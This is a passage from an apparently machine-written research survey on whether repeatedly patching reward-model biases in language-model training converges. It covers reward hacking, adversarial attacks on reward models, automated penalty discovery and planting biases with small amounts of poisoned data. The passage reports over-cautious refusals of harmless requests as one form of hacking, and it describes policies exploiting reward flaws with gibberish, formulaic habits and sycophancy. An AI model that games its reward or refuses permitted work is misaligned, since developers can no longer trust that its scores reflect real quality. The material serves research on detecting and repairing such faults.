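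Substitution did not spread to every related feature. In the training runs, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user questioned it, but the starting model already did this so often that there was little room for an increase. A length penalty might be expected to encourage sycophancy because sycophantic answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others.

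Other experiments support the general concern. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar length penalty to three other policies with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining reward hacking was over-cautious refusals. That finding is based on reading the answers, and there was no measured comparison with unpenalised policies.

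A separate audit of the Skywork reward model, which Lamparth and colleagues also summarise, examined 17 candidate features. The reward model scored responses higher for ten features that a strong language-model judge scored lower, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. A patch for length leaves all ten biases in place, so a policy could still exploit them.

### Retesting two published patches

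Best-of-N selection can test a patch with less compute than training. Lamparth and colleagues used it to compare Fein and colleagues' direction removal with a method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt, then picked the answer that each of the five reward models scored highest, with and without the patch.

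As intended, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length, from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five models went from giving higher scores to long answers to giving higher scores to short ones.

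The next table shows how this affected the chosen answers. The win rates compare answers chosen with and without the patch, adjusted for length, so 50% means no change. The GSM8K columns give the percentage of maths answers that were correct.

| Reward model | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted | GSM8K, no patch | GSM8K, direction removed | GSM8K, curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
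| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 46.2 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 51.7 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

Removing the direction improved the win rate for four of the five reward models. It helped most with DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for long answers within prompts. It hurt the AllenAI model, the only one that scored long answers lower before the patch. On maths, DeBERTa accounts for essentially all of the average gain, and the other four models barely changed. As in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues, patches helped most where the bias was large.

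This pattern is a problem if developers keep patching indefinitely. If they patch the largest biases first, later patches will bring smaller gains, but their side effects may not shrink. Adams used similar reasoning when advising IBM about rare software faults.

The comparison between the two methods deserves some caution because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. They also ran the competing method at its default strength, although its developers had found a somewhat higher setting best on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues had reported good results with trained policies. According to Lamparth and colleagues, direct preference optimisation on the calibrated scores raised length-adjusted win rates by 7 to 9.5 points.

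### Thirty published methods

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to confirm a clean success, but they fall short in different ways.

| Evidence about the policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other features were not adequately tracked | 12 |
| Effect on quality not measured or not isolated | 13 |

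For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of harm comes from the best-of-64 retest.

Some fixes failed because they removed useful signal. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often. The reward model's accuracy on long-form questions then fell from 61.5% to 52.6% (guessing gives 50%). Policies trained after balancing beat ordinarily trained policies in 57% of comparisons on technical questions but only 44% on dialogue.

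Bu and colleagues (2025) tried the same remedy, and their policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after. A language-model judge preferred these answers to an unpatched policy's in 25% of comparisons and preferred the unpatched policy's in 45%. Their own method learns how much length each prompt calls for. The policy trained with it won 37% of comparisons against the unpatched policy and lost 28%, with somewhat shorter answers.

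Some of the twelve works in the middle row report large gains. One causal data-augmentation method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33% to 52%, and another raised it from 19% to 37%. In a third study, human judges preferred the patched policy in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half. These results support patching, even if some patches also strengthened another bias.

These experiments give no way to tell whether the gains will last. A policy can improve on one measure while it gets worse on another, as the MMLU and TriviaQA results show. Few of the twelve works tracked any other feature of the policy's answers, and those that did mostly tracked length, which was often the feature they were patching. None of the 30 measured confidence, one of the features that a length patch is most likely to change.

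### Whether benchmark scores predict the policy

Developers use reward benchmarks as regression tests for their patches. These benchmarks can detect a patch that badly damages a reward model. For example, when one group reweighted training data to improve a reward model's results on RM-Bench, accuracy on one of the benchmark's easy safety subsets fell by 44 points because the new weights favoured short refusals, even of harmless requests.

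Average scores can hide serious weaknesses. When RM-Bench appeared, its top-ranked reward model scored 70.1% overall. It scored 89% on pairs where style favoured the better answer but 46.6%, worse than guessing, where style favoured the worse one.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy correlates with the quality of the policy optimised against it, but only loosely. In the most systematic study that Lamparth and colleagues describe, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to policies of substantially different quality. Collecting more answers per prompt for the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

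The benchmark probably performs at its best in this study, because label noise makes a reward model worse in general. A patch is meant to change one preference and leave overall accuracy alone, so a benchmark has much less to detect. In an older experiment by Shen and colleagues (2023), extra training made a reward model more consistent but changed its accuracy on preference tests by at most one point. Human raters still found the resulting policy more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

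Even among good reward models, one with a higher benchmark score can produce a worse policy. Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained policies with four reward models. The model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst policy on average, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each policy came from a single run, so chance may explain the reversal.

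The newer benchmarks have had less testing of this kind. RM-Bench compared its scores with trained policies once, for four reward models. RewardBench 2 found that a high-scoring reward model may not perform well in reinforcement learning when it and the policy come from different model families. This fits the audit theorem, in which the same patched reward model succeeds with one starting policy and fails with another.

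Fein et al. and Bharadwaj et al. both report that their patches lowered benchmark scores by less than one point. Drops that small are good evidence that the reward models still work in general, but almost no evidence about whether a policy trained on the patched scores would be better or worse.

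## Experiments that run the loop more than once

Developers can see whether the patch loop converges only by repairing a reward model, optimising a policy against it, and repeating both steps. Three studies have done this with language models. Wolf and colleagues retrained on fresh comparisons without naming any bias, Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker to find faults, and Baldo and colleagues had a language model write penalties while the policy was still training.

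### Four rounds of relabelling

Wolf and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Each round had three steps.

1. The latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model marked the better one.
2. A fresh reward model with 70 million parameters trained on the marked pairs.
3. A policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps, while the gold model tracked its true quality on 2,000 unseen prompts.

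Almost every version of the experiment used eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances, as long as each round's policy started again from the original model. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. The gains flattened after three rounds in most versions, and every version still showed a little overoptimisation after four.

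Part of that plateau probably comes from the size of the reward model. A version with 160 million parameters did better throughout, so the smaller model may have reached its capacity while there were still useful corrections to make, though four rounds are too few to tell.

The most important choice was what to do with old comparisons. Training on all of them, 4,000 pairs by the fourth round, gave the best policies, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. This could have helped by providing more data or by retaining examples of earlier mistakes. Wolf and colleagues also tried mixing pairs from every round while holding the total at 1,000, which separates the two effects. This did only slightly better than using the newest 1,000 pairs, so most of the benefit seems to come from the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had already found that reward models trained on more comparisons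 withstand more optimisation.

Fresh answers helped too, since a reward model trained on the newest 1,000 pairs clearly beat the first round's model, which had also trained on 1,000. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy, which would show how much of the improvement developers could get by collecting more labels at the outset.

Repairing the reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised it. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, which left little for further training to select from. Averaging the weights of the old and new policies helped overall but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting each round from the original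 model was the most reliable choice, although it discards whatever the policy had learned.

Average scores also missed some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of reward-model and gold scores. The two distributions matched best when the policy's answers resembled those in the newest training data, and they diverged again in every round as optimisation continued. Each round therefore widens the range of answers that the reward model scores reliably, but the policy then starts producing answers outside that range.

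The simulation is easier than real training in one respect, because the gold model always marks the answer it scores higher, so its labels contain no noise. The gold model also grades the finished policies, so if it overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write them counts as an improvement. The narrowing gap therefore shows that a reward model can learn to imitate its labeller on the answers that policies write, but not that the labeller is right.

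### When retraining settles down

Wolf and colleagues also ask what it would mean for this cycle to finish, using the idea of performative stability from research on predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A reward model is stable in this sense if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on the new policy's answers produces the same reward model.

A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point, with the remaining distance shrinking by a constant factor each round, if three conditions hold. The training loss must be smooth, it must be strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the resulting data. Wolf and colleagues point out that policy optimisation generally breaks the last condition, since a slightly different reward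 can have a very different optimal policy. In the earlier example of two rare faults, removing one caused the other to appear in nearly all of the policy's answers. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses either, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the cycle to settle, though it still may.

Stronger results exist for simpler problems. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written reward for a control task, such as regulating traffic. In each round, the method learns a correction to the reward from people's preferences between the behaviour of the optimised policy and that of a reference policy. The correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original scored too highly and leaves the rest unchanged. The guarantee against hacking mentioned earlier holds once the optimised policy stops changing between rounds.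 For a variant with extra exploration, the average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

This proof that a repair loop converges applies only to small, discrete tasks in which true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In language-model training, nobody has a complete list of the features that matter.

Retraining the reward model more often isn't enough on its own. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy during a single run. It reports that earlier algorithms of this kind "tank" after some number of batches, and that its own algorithm needs an additional adjustment to perform well.

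### Attacking the reward model until the attack fails

Waiting for an ordinary policy to stumble on a fault is slow. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy whose only purpose was to find answers that the reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second one R₂, and rewards the attacker for

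R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

provided that R₁ scores the answer above the starting policy's average for that prompt. With λ between 8 and 12, the attacker looks for answers that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes. The two models' disagreement takes the place of a human judgement that the answer is bad.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the reward model preferred an answer that human judges considered worse, based on about 50 pairs per method.

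| Target | Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13 | 24 | 83 |
| Nemotron 340B | 18 | 18 | 79 |

Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Attacks that worked on one model rarely worked on another.

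To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary good ones, marked the ordinary answers as better, and trained a new model from scratch on the old and new pairs. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded.

Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a simulated setting with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they showed little reward hacking and their answers grew only slightly longer. However, their best gold score was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so the repairs mainly delayed the decline.

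### Faults removed, or search exhausted

After two rounds, the reward model may have had no serious faults left, or only faults that this attacker could not find. The attack's design supports the second explanation because, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the attack cannot find faults that both reward models share. For example, if both models overrate long answers by two points and λ = 10, a long answer changes the attacker's reward by 2 − 10 × 2 = −18 points, so the attacker learns to avoid long answers.

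The two reward models in the simulated setting are also likely to share faults. They trained on the same pairs in a different order, so both would learn any bias in those pairs, such as a preference for lists. They would differ mainly through chance effects of training, and the attacker finds those differences.

The attacker also exploits different faults than an ordinary policy does. Bukharin and colleagues found that a policy trained for three times the optimal number of steps often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, rather than gibberish. Correcting the reward model's errors on gibberish could have left those quirks untouched.

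The longer training runs are evidence on the other side, because policy training is a separate search for faults that doesn't depend on R₂. If the repairs had fixed only the scores of bizarre answers that no policy would write, ordinary training should not have lasted longer. The repairs must also have removed some faults that policies exploit, perhaps because the new pairs lowered the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text in general. But when a search stops finding faults, that is weak evidence that none remain, which is the pesticide paradox again. Attacking the repaired model with a method built on a different principle would have been a better test.

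Performance barely improved after the second round, so further rounds of the same kind would not have helped much. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, probably because the attacker's answers were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. Each round also took about 224 A100 GPU-hours, as much as an entire conventional training run.

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with remedies that don't look for specific faults. Two of these use an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer. One takes the average score, and the other subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. Another method, RRM, adds training pairs in which the rejected answer belongs to a different prompt. Adv-RM matched or beat all of these in the simulated setting and gave the most stable training on real preference data, where RRM was a strong competitor. The methods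 can also be combined.

The disagreement penalty may have done less well because disagreement is informative only in extreme cases. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers. Penalising disagreement everywhere mostly adds noise to the training signal, whereas Adv-RM uses disagreement only to pick out the worst answers.

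### Writing penalties while the policy trains

The closest match to the patch loop comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their system, Dynalize, runs the loop inside a single training run. Every five steps, a large language model (the proposer) reads 32 of the policy's latest answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and describes at most one new habit as a penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against all active penalties, and the policy trains on

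score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

The system drops a penalty when no answer triggers it any more. It never tests whether a penalty improves true quality, so it skips the fourth step of the patch loop.

The policy was a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, it wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories. Benchmarks not used in training scored quality from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

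| | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, quality peaked higher and fell much less. Some drop from the peak is expected even without reward hacking, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by chance.

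Baldo and colleagues compare single runs graded by language models. The proposer was also the main judge, but the gains in counselling were as large or larger when two other models graded the same conversations. About half of the advantage in counselling comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic and is close to what the penalties target. The penalties still raised the average score on the other four criteria by 0.29 points.

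The system can only react to habits that have already spread. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered that habit. A habit must also appear in answers to at least two of the 16 prompts the proposer reads. A habit that occurs at random in 5% of answers meets this threshold in about 47% of the proposer's readings, while one that occurs in 1% meets it in only 4%.

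### Retraining on the biases that the system found

Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged, so the biases remain and the penalties have to counteract them. Baldo and colleagues tested whether retraining could remove the biases instead. They used the counselling run to build about 15,000 pairs, each matching a good reply that triggered no penalty with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They marked the first reply as better, added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model.

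The reward model's accuracy on the usual test set hardly changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. Training a policy on it without penalties led to reward hacking again. The policy's benchmark quality rose and then fell, while its score from the reward model kept rising.

The paper concludes that a policy is likely to find new exploits even after developers correct specific biases. It describes the 15 penalties that Dynalize wrote for the new reward model as mostly different from the original 20. The penalties' titles mostly differ, but many of their descriptions are very similar. The matches below are based on reading those descriptions, and another reader might match some penalties differently.

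| Penalty with the original reward model | Matching penalties after retraining |
|---|---|
| Stacked multi-part questions | Stacked multi-part questions; Expanding single question into multi-part chain |
| Excessive reflective restatement before question | Excessive restatement before question; Reflective restatement before question |
| Pre-emptive insight attribution | Over-interpretation beyond member's words; Leading interpretive preface before question |
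| Over-explaining technique rationale | Over-explaining clinical rationale |
| Either/or option menu framing | Stacking multiple choice options in questions |
| Over-specified behavioral instruction lists | Overly directive action prescription |

Nine of the 15 penalties match an original one, including one with exactly the same title. Three of the nine repeat other entries among the 15, so the 15 describe about 12 different habits. Six of these habits match original penalties. Praising the patient's insight and padding a message with hypothetical scenarios are borderline matches. The four new habits are very short replies, empty sign-offs, abstract questions, and asking how an exercise went before the patient has tried it.

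When an old habit returns, the patch for it has failed, which is little evidence about whether the supply of faults is endless. These patches probably failed because the original reward model already ranked many of the training pairs correctly, and such pairs teach it little. The clean reply in each pair had to score in the top quarter under that model, so if the rejected replies' scores were spread evenly over the whole range, the model would have ranked at least three-quarters of the pairs correctly. The real share may be lower, since bad habits tend to raise scores. By contrast, Bukharin and colleagues kept only rejected answers that the reward model had overrated, and Liu and colleagues kept only pairs that fooled the model.

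The patch seems to have created a new fault, very short replies. The proposer's example is the one-word reply "Night." More than half of the original 20 descriptions list added length as a fault, so the new pairs probably taught the reward model to prefer brevity. Fein and colleagues inferred the same kind of overcorrection in reward models whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers. Empty sign-offs such as "Talk soon!" may have the same cause, or the original reward model may have already encouraged them. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the original reward model on conversations of several turns, the proposer also flagged formulaic closings and unearned praise.

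That multi-turn run used the unpatched reward model, and its 13 penalties describe about 11 habits, five of which clearly match the original list. After retraining, six of 12 matched. If the 15,000 pairs had removed the old biases, the overlap after retraining should have been much smaller than the overlap between two runs with the same unpatched model. The numbers are small and the tasks differ, but there is no sign that retraining removed much.

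The overlap may also reflect the proposer's own tendencies. Its instructions mention stacked questions, added length and formulaic openings as typical problems, so it may report them for any reward model. The system also doesn't check whether the reward model favours the habits it reports. When He and colleagues ran such a check on a language model's proposals, fewer than half passed. Baldo and colleagues could settle the question by editing each old habit into new replies and comparing how often the two reward models prefer the edited version. The overall accuracy figure can't settle it, because a standard test set contains few pairs whose ranking depends on these habits.

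### Whether discoveries slow down

Baldo and colleagues list the training step at which each penalty first appeared, but they do not analyse the timing. Their list is enough to draw a discovery curve for a reward model's biases. The calculations below apply standard reliability formulas to it.

The Laplace trend test checks whether discoveries are slowing down. If they arrive at a constant rate over T steps, their times are spread evenly and should average about T/2. If they are slowing, more of them come early and the average is lower. For n discoveries with average time t̄, the test statistic is

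u = (t̄ − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

The denominator is how much the average typically varies by chance. A value below −1.96 would be significant evidence of a trend at the usual 5% level.

In counselling, the 20 penalties appeared at step 94.6 on average, against a midpoint of 100, so u = −0.42. In creative writing, 15 penalties appeared at step 79.7 on average, leaving out one that returned after the system had dropped it, and u = −1.36. Neither value of u is statistically significant.

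With only 20 discoveries, the test would detect a slowdown only half the time even if the discovery rate fell to about a fifth of its initial value during the run. The results are therefore consistent with either a constant rate or a substantial slowdown.

The Goel–Okumoto curve assumes a finite number of faults that are equally easy to find, and fitting it gives an estimate of the total. The best fit is the curve whose average discovery time equals the observed average. The table also includes a version of the counselling list with repeats merged, which reduces the original 20 penalties to 13 habits. For example, five of the 20 are for explaining why a technique or topic matters.

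| | Found by step 50 | By step 100 | By step 150 | By step 200 | u | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, as listed | 6 | 11 | 14 | 20 | −0.42 | 72 |
| Counselling, repeats merged | 6 | 10 | 10 | 13 | −1.52 | 17 |
| Creative writing | 6 | 11 | 13 | 15 | −1.36 | 21 |

Dynalize had found either about a quarter or about three-quarters of the counselling biases, depending on how they are counted. The larger estimate is also very sensitive to when the penalties appeared. If the 20 penalties had appeared an average of 5.4 steps later, which is about one round of proposals, the estimated total would have been infinite. For both lists as published, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly the number already found to infinity.

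Repeats enter the list because the system compares each new candidate only with the penalties active at the time. A habit that has faded and lost its penalty can return and be listed again under another name. Merging such entries gives a better count of distinct habits, but it removes the evidence that some of them keep returning.

Longer runs would help distinguish the fitted curve from a constant rate more in creative writing than in counselling. For creative writing, the fitted curve predicts 19 biases by step 400 and a constant rate predicts 30, a difference that would probably be visible. For the counselling list as published, the predictions are 34 and 40, and chance variation could easily hide that difference.

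The curve could also understate any slowdown. Each round of proposals can add only one penalty, so the system could not have recorded many biases at once if they appeared early. The cap did not always limit the count, though, because the system added only six penalties in about ten rounds during the first 50 steps.

A larger problem is that the policy changes during the run, which violates the assumption of fixed use. A bias becomes visible only after the policy has learned to exploit it, and penalizing old exploits may push the policy towards new ones. If new biases keep turning up at a steady rate, the reward model could therefore have many biases, or only a few that the policy reaches gradually.

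### Estimating the total from two runs

Ecologists have another way to estimate a population, called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake. For two samples of n₁ and n₂ with m in common, the estimate is n₁n₂/m. A common correction for small samples gives

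N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The single-turn and multi-turn counselling runs can serve as the two catches because they used the same reward model. Five habits clearly appear in both lists: stacked questions, menus of options, hedged questions, repeating what the patient has said, and commenting on the conversation itself. Three more appear in both if looser matches count: step-by-step instructions, reading extra meaning into the patient's words, and conversational filler at the start of a reply.

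| Counting method | Single-turn | Multi-turn | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed, clear matches | 20 | 13 | 5 | 48 |
| As listed, generous matches | 20 | 13 | 8 | 32 |
| Repeats merged, clear matches | 13 | 11 | 5 | 27 |
| Repeats merged, generous matches | 13 | 11 | 8 | 18 |

The merged rows are more appropriate because the method requires each item to be a distinct habit. They give an estimate of 18 to 27 habits in all, of which the two runs together had found 16 to 19. Taken at face value, this is encouraging, because developers could easily patch that many.

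This estimate is probably too low. The formula assumes that every bias is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. But common habits turn up in both runs and rare ones in neither, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. The runs also shared a proposer, so any bias it cannot detect would never be counted. However, some habits may be possible in only one setting, such as repeating oneself over several turns, which would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

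Capture–recapture estimates how many biases this proposer would eventually find with this reward model. That number could be small even if another kind of search would find many more. For example, AI searches of Firefox found many more bugs after years of fuzzing.

### Progress while exploits remain

A policy can improve before every exploit has been fixed. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* trained models on its repaired rubrics. Nearly 99% of the rubrics had been exploitable as first written. The system repaired each one at most twice, then used it for training even if the adversary could still exploit it.

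On a benchmark of medical tasks written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on unrepaired rubrics. The system also improved the training tasks as it went along, and much of the gain came from parts other than the adversary and its repairs. Adding those to an otherwise similar system accounted for 2.7 points. The improvement carried over beyond medicine in a larger model, which gained 6.6 points on difficult legal and financial tasks it had never trained on.

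The exploits were not very varied. Of the 12,147 that the system collected, a third contained false statements that no criterion penalised, and another third took advantage of loosely worded criteria. A rule that applies to all rubrics, such as always penalising invented facts, could prevent many of these exploits at once. Such a rule is easy to add to written criteria, but a learned reward model would have to learn it from better training data, and the 15,000 counselling pairs show how easily that can fail.

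In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, exploits also kept accumulating through the 100 rounds of patches to simulated social rules. But in most of the five rule systems tested, the policy reached its highest score early, so later exploits scored no higher than early ones.

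## Planting known faults to measure what a search misses

None of the searches described so far could measure how many biases it missed. A more direct test is to plant a bias and check whether the search finds it. Software engineers have evaluated their tests this way since the 1970s and have also studied how well planted faults represent real ones.

### Mutation testing

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed a way to measure how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a "less than" sign in place of a "greater than" sign. The tests detect a mutant if at least one test passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

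For example, a program can find the larger of two numbers by returning a if a > b and b otherwise. The table shows what this program and four mutants return in two tests where the correct answer is 5.

| Version | a = 3, b = 5 | a = 5, b = 3 | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | |
| a < b instead of a > b | 3 | 3 | Both tests |
| Always return a | 3 | 5 | First test |
| Always return b | 5 | 3 | Second test |
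| a ≥ b instead of a > b | 5 | 5 | Neither |

The first test alone gives a mutation score of 50%. It misses the mutant that always returns b, so the programmer can see that the tests need a case where the first number is larger. Adding the second test raises the score to 75%.

No test can detect the last mutant. It takes a different path from the original program only when the two numbers are equal, and then either number is the right answer. Programmers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the score, which would make the score here 100%. But no general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so in a large program the score is usually somewhat too low.

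Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The first, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues make in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, is that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or "close" to correct. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple errors also tend to catch much more complex ones.

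The first assumption doesn't carry over to reward models, because nobody writes their weights by hand and there is no reason to expect a biased model to be one small change away from an unbiased one. The second assumption might carry over, in which case a search that finds a simple planted bias, such as a preference for one word, would also tend to find complicated ones, such as a preference for confidence only when the answer is hard to check.

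### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the coupling effect on 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they recreated two versions of the program that differed only in the fix. They then checked whether the test that had exposed the fault also detected any mutants that the developers' other tests had missed.

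The new test detected additional mutants for 73% of the faults. This is partly because a new test often runs code that no earlier test had reached. Tests that reached new code detected 28 additional mutants on average. The other tests detected two on average, and 40% of them detected none.

The remaining 95 faults had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better or additional kinds of mutant would cover 32 of them. In one of those 32, a programmer looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They could think of no suitable kind of small change for the other 63, which were 18% of all the faults.

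They also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, even after allowing for how much code they ran. But somebody had already found each fault in the sample and could reproduce it with a test. The coupling rate could be lower for faults that nobody has found.

The size of a test suite also affects the comparison. Suppose each test has an independent 5% chance of detecting any given mutant and a 2% chance of detecting a real fault. Ten tests then detect 40% of mutants on average and have an 18% chance of detecting the fault. A hundred tests detect 99% of mutants and have an 87% chance. Mutation score and fault detection both rise with suite size, but among suites of equal size the score would not predict which ones detect the fault.

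In 2018, researchers compared test suites of equal size on large C and Java programs and found only weak correlations between mutation score and the detection of real faults. The suites with the highest scores still found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

These findings are compatible. The Java programs had about 640 mutants for each real fault. If the test that catches the fault detects only two more mutants, it raises the score by 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary differences between suites easily hide that. The total score can therefore be a poor guide to whether a suite catches a particular fault, even when a few specific mutants are closely tied to that fault.

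During code review, Google shows programmers a few undetected mutants in the code they have just changed, so they can write tests for them, and doesn't rely on the total score. Google's engineers reported in 2021 that for about 70% of the serious past bugs they examined, this system would have shown an undetected mutant tied to the bug when someone introduced it. For a bias search, too, the list of planted biases it missed is probably more useful than the percentage it found.

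### Estimating how many real faults remain

Planted faults can also give an estimate of the number of real ones, a method known as error seeding. If a search finds s of S planted faults, its success rate is s/S. If it finds real faults at the same rate and has found n of them, the estimated total is

N = nS/s

Suppose developers plant 50 faults and a search finds 40 of them, along with 24 real faults. The estimated total is 24 × 50/40 = 30 real faults, which leaves six unfound. This is the capture–recapture formula, with planted faults in place of marked fish.

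The estimate is too low if planted faults are easier to find than real ones. If the search finds 80% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones, the 24 real finds come from a total of 60, and 36 remain instead of the estimated six. The estimated total is off by the ratio of the two success rates, and the success rate for real faults can't be calculated from the search results.

People tend to plant the faults they can think of, which are also the ones they or their colleagues would look for, so planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. But in one set of programs widely used in software research, hand-planted faults were harder to detect than the real faults in another program, while automatically generated mutants were about as hard to detect as the real faults.

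Planting fewer faults also makes the estimate less certain. If the search finds 40 of 50 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 66% to 90%, which puts the total number of real faults between 27 and 36. If it finds 8 of 10, the success rate is still 80%, but the range for the total widens to between 25 and 54.

### How little data it takes to plant a bias

Developers can easily plant a bias in a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 preference pairs and removed those with the kind of formatting they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had that formatting, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. The table shows how often this model preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs of otherwise identical answers.

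| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 100 pairs or fewer were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. Policies trained on the biased reward models then used the favoured formatting more often. Developers can also plant other kinds of bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, a reward model with a planted preference for the word "AI" favoured answers containing it in 76.9% of pairs.

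If 100 pairs can create a preference for lists, a training-data patch of at least that size can create an unintended preference for anything else its winning answers have in common. Bharadwaj and colleagues used at least 500 pairs for each bias. The very short replies that appeared after Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model may be an example of this effect. However, the planted pairs differed only in formatting, so they were probably more effective than the same number of pairs with an accidental pattern would be.

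Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model before and after other researchers trained it to remove several biases, none of them related to formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. A test of only the targeted biases would have missed both changes.

### Which planted biases a policy finds

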